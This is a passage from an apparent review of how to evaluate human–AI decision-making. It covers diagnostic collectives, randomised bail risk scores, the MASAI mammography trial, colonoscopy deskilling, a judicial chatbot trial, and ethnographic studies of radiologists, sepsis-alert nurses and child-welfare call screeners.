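*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) pooled 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with lists from five language models. The physicians had diagnosed 2,133 written cases on an online platform without seeing the models' answers. A diagnosis earned 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on how accurate the list's source had been on other cases.

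A doctor might put pneumonia first, while one model puts heart failure first and another puts pleurisy first, but all three put a blood clot second. With equal weights, the clot gets 1.5 points and each of the other diagnoses gets one. The clot wins even though none of the three ranked it first, because they made different mistakes.

Individual models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and a physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Two models were more likely to make the same wrong first choice than a model and a physician were. Adding one physician therefore improved every model, even though most models outperformed the average physician. Adding the best model to a group of physicians also improved the group more than adding another physician did.

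The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the best of them gained least from human help, so newer models would probably gain less. The platform chose cases partly for their educational value, which may have left out routine ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect.

Xu and colleagues' experiment makes a more direct comparison, with mixed results. The model's suggestions made workers more accurate, but combining the model with assisted workers gave 69.3% on the full test, the same as combining it with unassisted workers. On the 122 hard questions, a perfect chooser between the model's answer and the workers' majority vote would have scored highest with unassisted workers. This fits the idea that unassisted workers' answers were less accurate but more different from the model's. With single workers instead of majority votes,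 the perfect chooser would have scored higher with assisted workers.

Having people and the AI answer separately also has drawbacks. People who never see the AI's evidence can't learn from it, and they can't discuss the question with the AI and reach an answer that neither had at first, as some of the trivia teams did. Showing evidence without a verdict may be a reasonable compromise, at least for newcomers. Having a doctor read every case independently is also expensive. Zöller and colleagues suggest calling in a second doctor only when the first disagrees with the models or is unsure.

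### Bots in larger groups

In bigger groups, a machine can be useful without being good at the task. For *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people to play a colouring game in 230 networks of 20 positions each. *局部随机行为机器人可促进人类整体协作* (2017), a Chinese commentary on the experiment, explains the rules. Each player controlled one position and chose orange, green or purple, seeing only the colours of immediate neighbours. The group earned a bonus if it reached a colouring within five minutes in which no two neighbours matched.

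Such a group can easily get stuck. A player whose neighbours are orange, green and purple will clash with someone whatever she picks, so she has no reason to change colour, and her neighbours may have none either. A random change nearby can make a colour available to her that doesn't clash.

In some networks, Shirado and Christakis included three simple bots that sometimes chose at random. Bots with a little randomness and a central position cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%, and they helped most when the problem was hard. The bots also changed how people played with each other, so the benefit spread beyond the bots' own neighbours.

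In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis (*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, 2020) had 1,024 people play a game in which they could contribute to a common good or hold back. Cooperation usually decays in such games, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots changed who was connected to whom. This worked better than other strategies the researchers tried.

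Tsvetkova and colleagues argue in *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) that mixed groups of people and machines need a sociology of their own. The colouring game is a good example of why. A bot that sometimes picks colours at random is a poor player, but it is valuable for its effect on the people around it. Comparing the group with its better member would miss this effect, and an evaluator who paired each bot with one person would not see most of it. A bot whose influence travels from neighbour to neighbour could presumably spread a mistake in the same way.

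## Trials and natural experiments in working organisations

Decisions at work affect other people, and the same employees make them for years, whereas a player who fails at the colouring game loses a small bonus and the game ends after five minutes. A judge who releases someone dangerous may face public criticism, but hardly anyone notices if she jails a person who would have caused no trouble. An employee who overrides the software may have to explain why to a supervisor, so agreeing with it is safer for her. She also has other cases waiting, and over the months she may learn where the software fails, or stop checking it.

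These pressures can increase or decrease reliance. Researchers have studied real decisions by randomly providing advice, randomising a whole workflow, using an accidental fault as a natural experiment, and comparing the same workers before and after AI was introduced.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher knows the correct answers, but in a working organisation the decision itself often determines whether anyone will learn the correct answer. If a judge releases someone after an arrest, court records later show whether the police arrested him again. If she keeps him in jail, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

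If the rearrest rate among released people falls from 20% to 15% after a court adopts risk-assessment software, the judge may have become better at choosing whom to release, or she may be jailing more people, including many who would not have been rearrested if released. The rearrest rate can't distinguish between these explanations because it leaves out everyone in jail.

Researchers can never observe what a jailed person would have done if released. Mammography has a milder version of this problem. Doctors take biopsies only from women whom radiologists recall, so a radiologist who clears a mammogram doesn't find out at the time whether she missed a cancer. But a missed cancer may cause symptoms later, and researchers who wait can count it.

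### Giving a judge risk scores at random

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe a field experiment that gave a judge risk scores in randomly selected cases. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a first hearing chooses between a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit, and cash bail. (Some people pay the bail and go free, so cash bail doesn't always mean jail.)

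The scores come from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and nine factors from his criminal history to rate the risk that he will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The arrested person did not know whether the judge had seen the recommendation, so it could affect his behaviour only through the judge's decision.

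Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, developed a way to avoid the selective labels problem in this experiment. Suppose the judge decides 1,000 cases without the recommendation and releases 600 people who commit no new crime and 150 who do. In another 1,000 cases, the judge sees the recommendation and releases 605 people who commit no new crime and 135 who do, which is 15 fewer releases followed by a crime.

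Nobody can count the people who received cash bail needlessly. But because chance decided which cases went into which group, both groups contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge released five more of them, then five fewer received cash bail. The judge has therefore made 20 fewer mistakes, even though the total number of mistakes in each group remains unknown. In symbols:

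FP(with) − FP(without) = TN(without) − TN(with)

Here FP, for false positives, is the number of people who received cash bail needlessly, and TN, for true negatives, is the number released who stayed out of trouble. (The version that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025 prints this equation with the right-hand side reversed.)

The real data cover 1,891 first arrests. The researchers could calculate the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

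| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Judge did not see it (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 24.5% when the judge had. The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases either way, so the recommendations affected who received cash bail much more than how many people did. Seeing them made no measurable difference to the share of wrong decisions.

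The formula never decided a case by itself in the experiment, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still compare it with the judge by looking at the cases where the two disagreed. In 195 of the 943 cases that the judge decided alone, the judge released someone for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and the records show what those people did. If about a quarter of them, 49 people, committed a new crime, then the judge was wrong about those 49 and the formula was wrong about the other 146, so the formula made 97 more mistakes than the judge in these cases.

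In another 89 cases, the judge imposed cash bail and the formula recommended release, so the outcome of release is unknown. If all 89 people would have stayed out of trouble, the judge was wrong every time, and the formula's excess shrinks from 97 mistakes to 8. If all 89 would have committed a crime, the excess grows to 186. The other group of cases narrows this range further, because there the judge imposed cash bail on only 70 people whom the formula would have released.

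Based on the real outcomes, the formula alone would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge. Whether it was worse overall depends on how much weight that mistake gets. For new crimes in general, the judge did clearly better only if a needless cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a crime. For violent crimes, the threshold is 0.35. The abstract's claim that algorithms classify worse than the judge is therefore less secure for new crimes in general than it sounds. The same method showed that Llama 3, a language model from 2024, would also have been harsher than the judge, although nobody had used it in the courtroom.

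This design can test for augmentation and, within the limits of those ranges, for complementarity. It is weaker at detecting over-reliance because each case has only one decision. Researchers can estimate the recommendation's net effect across many cases, but they can't identify the cases in which it changed the judge's mind. A judge who sees the recommendation in half of all cases may also learn what drives it and apply that knowledge in the other half, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

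Ben-Michael and colleagues' definition of a mistake also has a limit. They count cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime if released on a signature bond, even if that person pays the bail and commits the crime anyway.

Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes the results as one judge's track record, and they come from interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases. But they fit the wider evidence. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on risk assessment tools in criminal justice and found that they have changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

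### Randomising a whole screening programme

Sweden's MASAI trial randomised women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to an AI-supported workflow, in which only the mammograms that the AI scored highest got a second reader. The AI-supported workflow cut reading work by 44%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software also supported the radiologists' decisions while they read.

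According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers analysed the trial in three stages. The first, a safety check on 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The second covered all 105,934 women and found a clear increase in detection with AI. For the third, the researchers waited for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. These include the cancers that radiologists missed, so counting them fills in many of the missing labels.

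| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom radiologists cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial showed that AI-supported reading was not worse than double reading by more than a preset margin. It did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. AusDoc reported a 12% reduction in its headline, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

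In the table, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The groups should have started with the same amount of cancer, so most of the extra cancers would otherwise have gone undetected until at least the next screening round. Finding them early may save lives, but some may be overdiagnoses, meaning cancers that would never have harmed the woman.

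*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a small invasive cancer can also be one that would never have caused harm. If AI mainly finds cancers early, the next screening round should find fewer cancers in the AI group. None of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

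MASAI provides strong evidence for hospitals deciding whether to replace one workflow with another, but it can't show which part of the new workflow produced the gain. The sorting may have given radiologists more time for difficult mammograms, or the software's support may have drawn their attention to cancers they would have overlooked. The trial can't test for complementarity because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. It also can't measure over-reliance, because the published comparisons don't separate the mistakes the software led radiologists to make from those they would have made unaided.

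In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so they could not over-rely on it at that stage. Any mammogram that the AI scored above a threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Comparing such a study with MASAI could show whether seeing the AI's output helps or hinders radiologists, but only if the software and the patients were similar.

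The software is also updated faster than evidence about it accumulates. MASAI used version 1.7 of the Transpara software. In a retrospective comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would send more of the detectable cancers to two radiologists, so a hospital that installs it runs a slightly different workflow from the one in the trial.

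### When the scores were wrong by accident

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps by calculating a risk score from county records. For a time, a software fault made the system compute some of the inputs incorrectly, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. The fault created conditions that would have been unethical to create deliberately.

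Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied the episode in their 2020 paper *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They recalculated the scores that the tool should have shown and compared them with what the screeners saw and did. Screeners were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong. Among calls displaying the same high score, they sent investigators less often when the score was far too high than when it was correct. This held even for the highest scores, where a screener needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool.

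The screeners had other evidence, including the call itself and the county's records on the family, so they could notice that a score didn't fit without knowing that the tool was faulty. Later interviews and observations of child-welfare workers show more fully how they use such information.

Screeners followed wrong scores less often than right ones, but the wrong scores may still have influenced them. A screener who weighted the score and her own judgment equally would show the same pattern. To measure over-reliance, a researcher has to compare families with the same correct score but different displayed scores, and see how much the error changed the decision. The fault also wasn't random, because it affected families with particular kinds of records, who may have differed from other families in ways that also influenced the screeners.

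The corrected score is also not a ground truth, because it is only what the tool would have displayed without the fault, and the tool can be wrong about a child even when it works as intended. The selective labels problem also applies here, because the county learns much less about families it doesn't investigate. An accidental fault can therefore provide good evidence on whether workers notice a malfunction and some evidence on over-reliance, but it can't establish complementarity unless researchers also find out what happened to the children.

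Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, reports a more pessimistic result. He had professional recruiters assess job applications and randomly assigned them AI recommendations of higher or lower quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time and effort on each application and more often simply accepted the AI's choice. Recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved. These effects came mainly from the experienced recruiters.

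Dell'Acqua's explanation is that recruiters gain less from checking an AI that is right more often. Checking less can be a sensible use of their time, but in his experiment it reduced accuracy by more than the better AI added. He varied the AI's quality at random, so he could attribute the difference to quality, which is impossible when a firm simply buys a better product. But the recruiters were assessing applications for a study and would never have to work with the people they picked.

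The findings on call screeners and recruiters may be compatible. The screeners had rich evidence of their own and faced serious consequences if a child came to harm. The tool's errors also came from missing or garbled records, which a person looking at the same records could notice. A better AI makes fewer such obvious errors, so the remaining ones may be harder to catch, and people have less reason to look for them.

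### Doctors working without their AI again

In colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 685-patient trial by Repici and colleagues, in which software that marks possible growths on the video raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

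In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how the same doctors performed with the software off, using records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, when the doctors were using it for some patients. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

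A loss of skill would explain this fall, but so would several other things. The two periods involved different patients, and doctors would have found fewer adenomas if fewer patients had them in the second period. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex, but patients can differ in ways that the records omit. The doctors may also have been busier in the second period. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so it can't rule out a change that affected every doctor at the time.

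The speed of the fall is another reason for doubt. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measuring loss of skill with regular tests in which people work without AI:

drift rate = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) ÷ time between the tests

The midpoints of the two periods are about three months apart, so the Polish doctors' adenoma detection rate fell by about 2 percentage points a month. At that pace they would stop finding adenomas within a year, which is implausible. Experienced doctors probably don't forget what an adenoma looks like in a few months, but they may have become used to waiting for the software to mark one and searched less actively without it. A few weeks without AI might reverse that habit, while lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Repeated tests could distinguish the two, but a single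 before-and-after comparison can't. Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only in a simulation, so their paper adds no evidence that real doctors lose skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?* searched the literature up to August 2026 and bases its account of skill loss in colonoscopy on this one study. Its author used his judgment to select sources rather than including every relevant one, so he may have left out a replication. He treats the finding as a signal that needs testing.

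A stronger design would introduce the software at different hospitals in a random order and regularly test every doctor without it. Hospitals still waiting for it would show how detection rates change when nobody uses AI. Before-and-after studies of this kind don't measure over-reliance in particular cases or complementarity, but they can detect loss of skill, which trials that randomise patients for a single comparison usually can't.

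Loss of skill can make AI look better in such a trial. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before the software is introduced. A year later they still find them in 28% with the software, but in only 22% without it. A trial that starts then, with the same doctors treating both groups, will show that AI raises detection by six percentage points, although patients are no better off than they were a year earlier. The pretrial experiment also used the same judge in both conditions. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to measure unaided performance before anyone starts using the AI.

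### A chatbot for trial judges

The studies so far mostly concern software that gives a score or marks an image. Field trials of language models are newer, and their results are harder to grade. For open-ended diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one randomised trial, which used written cases instead of patients. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

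In a much larger trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomised 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, about half of the country's total, into three groups. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches Pakistani statutes and judgments and cites the passages it uses. The first group of 1,197 judges received the chatbot and a course on using it, including how to check for invented citations. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 received only the general course.

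Giving two groups the chatbot separates the effect of access from the effect of training. Judges who took the specific course used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those who took the general one. They also used it more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

Court records list cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts with more and fewer judges in the first group. At the median level of exposure, a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. This comparison is less secure than one between individual judges, because a district's exposure may depend on how many of its judges enrolled as well as on the random assignment of the chatbot among them. The districts looked similar at the start, which reduces this concern.

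It is much harder to establish whether the decisions were good. Appeals fell slightly, but an appeal rate has its own selective labels problem, since it misses wrong judgments that the loser can't afford to challenge. The court records also end in 2024, so they omit later appeals.

As a second check, the researchers had a GPT model compare judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the trial, and the model rated the later ones slightly higher. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choice 70.6% of the time, close to the 73.0% agreement between the two lawyers. But the judges with JudgeGPT also submitted more text that looked AI-written, and a language model may give higher ratings to writing that resembles its own. A higher rating also doesn't show that the judge reached the right verdict, because a wrong judgment can still be clear and well organised.

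The trial is therefore good evidence that the chatbot and training together raised output, but weak evidence about whether the decisions were correct. It can't identify over-reliance because nobody knows which of JudgeGPT's answers were wrong, and it can't test for complementarity because JudgeGPT never decided cases alone. It also didn't test whether judges who used the chatbot became worse at working without it.

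### Rare harm behind a good average

MASAI had about 53,000 women in each group, which is very large for a medical trial. Suppose the software always gives a low score to one aggressive type of cancer that affects one woman in 20,000. Each group would contain only two or three women with it. Even if AI-supported reading missed every one of them and double reading caught them all, the difference would be too small to detect among the roughly 80 to 90 interval cancers in each group.

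More patients would solve only part of the problem, because an average also cancels harms against benefits. AI-supported screening found about 74 more cancers than standard reading would have found in a group of that size. It may have found 74 extra cancers and missed none that two radiologists would have caught, or found 94 extra and missed 20. Nobody knows which happened, because each woman went through only one of the two workflows. A hospital might accept missing 20 cancers to find 94 others, but it would want to know about the 20, particularly if they were all in women with the same type of cancer or from the same ethnic group.

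Trials also tend to leave out the conditions under which rare failures occur. Researchers keep the software version fixed, train the staff and watch for problems. A faulty update that reaches every hospital overnight, like the corrupted inputs in Allegheny County, is unlikely during the study. Looking directly for rare harm is often more informative than enlarging the trial. For example, a hospital could have a second radiologist reread a random sample of the mammograms that the software scored as low risk, without telling her the score.

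## Ethnography of people working with AI

Ethnography can uncover problems that nobody thought to look for. By contrast, a hospital that has a second radiologist reread low-risk mammograms has already guessed where its software might do harm. An ethnographer spends weeks or months in a workplace, watches people do their jobs, asks them about what she saw and takes detailed notes. Suchman used this approach to study people working with photocopiers, and Hutchins to study people working with navigation instruments.

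### Work as written and work as done

Safety researchers contrast a written procedure, which describes how a job should go, with "work as done", which is what people do when the phone rings, a record is missing and six patients are waiting. People sometimes skip a step that matters, but they also do useful things that no procedure mentions, and an organisation may depend on these without knowing it.

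People can also follow the same procedure and still work in very different ways. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three radiology departments at a large American teaching hospital. Regulatory guidelines required radiologists to form their own judgment before opening the AI's result. Radiologists in all three departments did this, so an auditor would have found no difference between them. But the AI's results regularly affected the final diagnosis in only one department.

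### Judging a field study

Readers of a field study should check how the researcher gained access, because a workplace that welcomes an observer may be better run than one that refuses. Lebovitz and colleagues studied Urbanside, a well-resourced hospital with leading experts, and they suspect that hospitals with less money use AI more carelessly. Access can also create loyalties. For *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018), Elish studied a hospital alert system by collaborating with the Duke University team developing it. She then co-wrote a paper about the system with members of that team, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). Collaborating this way lets a researcher see things that outsiders don't, but it also makes her a colleague of people who want the tool to succeed.

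Ethnographers usually choose sites for the contrast between them rather than at random. The three Urbanside departments shared a hospital and a legal system but diagnosed different conditions with different tools. If the departments had also been in different hospitals, the comparison would have been harder to interpret.

Researchers need to see enough ordinary work, including nights, busy days and breakdowns. Lebovitz and colleagues spent more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists over ten months of 2019, and took notes on over 1,000 cases. Some of these cases occurred while the AI was out of service. In one, a radiologist messaged the technician for the AI's result, then phoned him, put the scan aside and read another. When she learned that the system was down, she went through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report. A record of how people respond to AI outputs would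 omit this case because there was no output, yet the case shows how much she had come to depend on the tool.

Good field notes separate what people said and did from what the researcher thinks it meant. At Urbanside, the radiologists were also training students and residents, so they often explained their reasoning aloud. This let the observers hear what a radiologist thought before she saw the AI's result, which workplaces rarely record.

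Interviews are more informative when they are about specific events. Of the 33 interviews at Urbanside, 21 were short conversations during work or breaks, often about a case the researcher had just watched. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), researchers sat in on meetings at a child-welfare agency and noted when people grew frustrated with an algorithm. They then asked about those moments in 20 interviews.

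Interviews alone can make practice look better than it is. In *Comparing observed and preferred instruction in robotic surgery*, researchers watched ten operations and held 20 interviews with surgeons and trainees. The teaching they observed differed substantially from what interviewees said they preferred.

After observing, the researcher labels passages in the notes, which is called coding, and compares passages with the same label. Lebovitz and colleagues began with broad labels and noticed how often radiologists expressed doubt. The researchers then returned to collect more observations about doubt and developed narrower codes, such as "pausing to consider AI results" and "quickly disregarding AI results".

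A researcher can easily build an explanation that fits only the notes she remembers. To guard against this, she should search for negative cases, which contradict her explanation, and test rival explanations. Lebovitz and colleagues tested two explanations for why only one department used the AI tools' results: that senior radiologists used the tools differently from junior ones, and that attitudes to AI differed between departments. They found neither difference, which ruled out both explanations.

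The observer's presence may also change what people do. A radiologist might examine the AI's output more carefully with a researcher sitting next to her. This could have made the most diligent department at Urbanside look better than it was. But it can't have affected everyone strongly, because other radiologists dismissed the AI's results while the researchers watched.

### Three departments and three tools

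The three departments used AI to look for lung cancer and breast cancer, and to estimate the maturity of children's bones, or "bone age", which doctors use to decide whether a slow-growing child needs treatment. In each department, the AI's result usually differed from the radiologist's first judgment and came without an explanation.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
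| Doubt before seeing the AI's result | High | High | Lower |
| Workload | Heavy | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight bone ages a day, among 40 to 50 other cases |
| Evidence for checking the AI's result | Detailed CT slices with adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Mammograms from two angles, earlier mammograms, health records | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images |
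| Usual response when the AI disagreed | Investigate, and often revise the diagnosis | Glance at the marked area and dismiss it | Look at the X-ray again and keep the first answer |

When the lung tool marked an unexpected spot, radiologists zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared older scans. One radiologist investigated three marks that he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call this interrogating the AI, though the radiologists were examining the scan. The only successful display in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment similarly gave people evidence to examine, without the AI's verdict or reasoning.

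But the lung radiologists investigated mainly when the AI disagreed with them. If they and the AI both found nothing, they felt reassured and moved on. This agreement is weak evidence that there are no nodules if both tend to miss the same ones, and the department would not catch such misses despite its careful habits.

Lebovitz and colleagues call the lung department's approach "engaged augmentation", a term that describes how the radiologists worked. They had no data on patient outcomes, so they couldn't measure whether results improved. The lung radiologists may have added false nodules to their reports, and the breast radiologists may have been right to dismiss a tool that marked a lot of harmless tissue. In one breast case, a radiologist called a patient back because of an area the AI left unmarked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged the area benign. The AI may have been right,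 but nobody had the long-term follow-up to confirm it.

The paper also argues that unengaged use is close to automation, because people blindly accept or blindly ignore the AI. The observations don't support this well. Radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments mostly ignored the AI when its result differed from their own, which is closer to working without it, except that it takes an extra click.

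Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the lung radiologists engaged with the AI: they had more doubt for it to resolve, more time than the breast radiologists, and better images to check it against. These differences occurred together, so a study of three departments can't show which mattered most. An experiment could separate them. For example, the bone-age algorithm could produce a map of the parts of the X-ray that most influenced its answer, but Urbanside's version didn't include it. A hospital could show the map to a random half of its radiologists.

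The bone-age department also shows how much an agreement rate depends on what researchers count as agreement. In published tests, the tool matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" more than 95% of the time. At Urbanside, its estimate of the child's bone age roughly matched the radiologist's in only about a third of cases. Both figures can be correct, because a radiologist's estimate of eight years and the tool's estimate of nearly ten may both lead to a verdict of "normal". From the published figure, the hospital would have expected its radiologists to work well with the tool, but the tool confused them most of the time.

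### Where the correct answers came from

During the same year, the researchers also followed 23 managers at Urbanside, most of them practising radiologists, as they evaluated five AI tools to decide which to adopt (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021, *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*). The researchers observed 31 meetings, read more than 150 articles about diagnostic AI and held 22 interviews, interviewing some managers repeatedly to see how their opinions changed.

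The managers began with a published measure, the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The breast tools had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.88, both higher than those of the radiologists they were compared with. When the managers tested all five tools on the hospital's own cases, every one disappointed them. One manager called the brain tool's tumour outlines "atrocious".

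While looking for the reason, the managers started to question the ground truth.

| Tool | Developers' ground truth | Urbanside's ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | Outlines drawn by one of four experts and approved by a neuroradiologist | Outlines drawn by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age | Average of three radiologists' estimates | Average of two radiologists' estimates |
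| Mammograms | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's reading |
| Breast ultrasound | Biopsy results or a physician's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist's reading |
| Urgent chest X-rays | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior radiologists |

The hospital tested the breast tools against a weaker ground truth than the developers had used. When a tool disagreed with the hospital's radiologist, the test counted the tool as wrong, even if a biopsy would have proved it right. The disappointing results therefore don't show how inaccurate these tools were.

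The managers also found that the experts who labelled mammograms for one study had not looked at the patients' earlier images, because the developers wanted to give people and the AI the same information. A radiologist who ignored earlier images at work would be committing malpractice. For the chest tool, the managers themselves changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which affected how many patients moved up the queue. When they projected their own expert's brain tumour outlines on a screen, they couldn't agree whether the outlines were right.

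Errors in the ground truth can change which tool looks better. Suppose an expert labels scans "clot" or "no clot" and is right 90% of the time. Tool A is right 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to hers. It matches her label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

Tool B is right only 90% of the time but makes exactly the same mistakes as the expert, as it might if it had been trained on her labels. It therefore scores 100% when graded against those labels, and the hospital would buy it even though it is the less accurate tool.

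The managers moved ahead with three of the tools despite their doubts. They tolerated mistakes from the chest tool because it only reordered the queue, and a radiologist would still read every X-ray. They liked the brain tool because their existing way of measuring tumours was poor. The future of the two breast tools remained unclear. These decisions depended at least as much on what would happen after an error as on the accuracy figures.

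In a later article for managers, Lebovitz and colleagues (2023) argued that the most important question to ask about an AI tool is how good its ground truth is. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* makes the more general argument stated in its title. Some ground truths are still more reliable than others; a biopsy, for example, is much better evidence of cancer than one radiologist's opinion. Where no such test exists, researchers can ask several experts to label each case using the information they would have at work, report how often the experts disagree, and check whether the evaluation's conclusions depend on which expert's labels are used.

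### The nurses behind a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat if they recognise it early. Sepsis Watch, the alert system that Elish studied at Duke, estimates emergency department patients' risk of sepsis. Rapid response nurses monitored the scores and told the doctors about patients at risk.

The nurses' formal task was to pass the AI system's messages on to doctors, but *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) found that this took a great deal of unplanned work. The system upset the usual hierarchy because nurses were now telling doctors which of the doctors' own patients needed attention. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that some doctors responded with indifference or suspicion. When they asked why the AI had flagged a patient, the nurse Dina Sarro had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm".

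The nurses therefore had to work out how to deliver a warning so that a doctor would act on it. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a recorded talk with Sarro, describes how the nurses drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", because the new system had broken working relationships that the nurses had to mend. They argue that hospitals often fail to notice or value this work.

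Repair work complicates any measurement of the system. Suppose the hospital's records show that doctors treated 80% of flagged patients within an hour. That figure reflects both how doctors respond to AI and how skilled the nurses are at persuading them. Another hospital could install identical software, send the alerts straight to doctors' phones and get much worse results. Even at Duke, a cut in nursing staff could make the alert less effective without any change in the software. An evaluator who knows about the nurses can record who delivered each warning and compare the results.

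Elish and Watkins give good evidence that the nurses did this work, but weaker evidence about how often an alert would have failed without them.

### What the call screeners were deciding

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) studied the Allegheny screeners whose tool had once displayed faulty scores. They used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches someone work and asks questions along the way. They found that the screeners' reliance on the tool depended on what they knew about a family beyond the tool's data, what they believed the tool could do, the pressure their organisation put on them to follow it, and whether they thought it was predicting the right thing.

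*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* explains that the risk score estimates the chance of bad outcomes in the months after a call about a child. A screener may be more concerned with whether the child is safe now. If she declines to investigate a family with a high score and the county removes the child a year later, an evaluator could record her decision as an error. She might reply that the call gave no grounds for an investigation. Better data can't settle this dispute, because the screener and the evaluator disagree about what the decision was for.

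GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), which describes a companion study, reports that the screeners' decisions had smaller racial disparities than the tool's recommendations would have produced. One worker thought that a prison term ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today". An evaluator who treated every override as under-reliance would count even the overrides that reduced these disparities against the screeners.

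A log of overrides misses disagreements that don't lead to an override. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) cites a finding that frontline workers sought a supervisor's approval to override scores they thought were wrong. A screener who expects her supervisor to refuse may follow the score without asking. The log would record that she agreed with the tool, but an observer might hear her complain about the score to a colleague.

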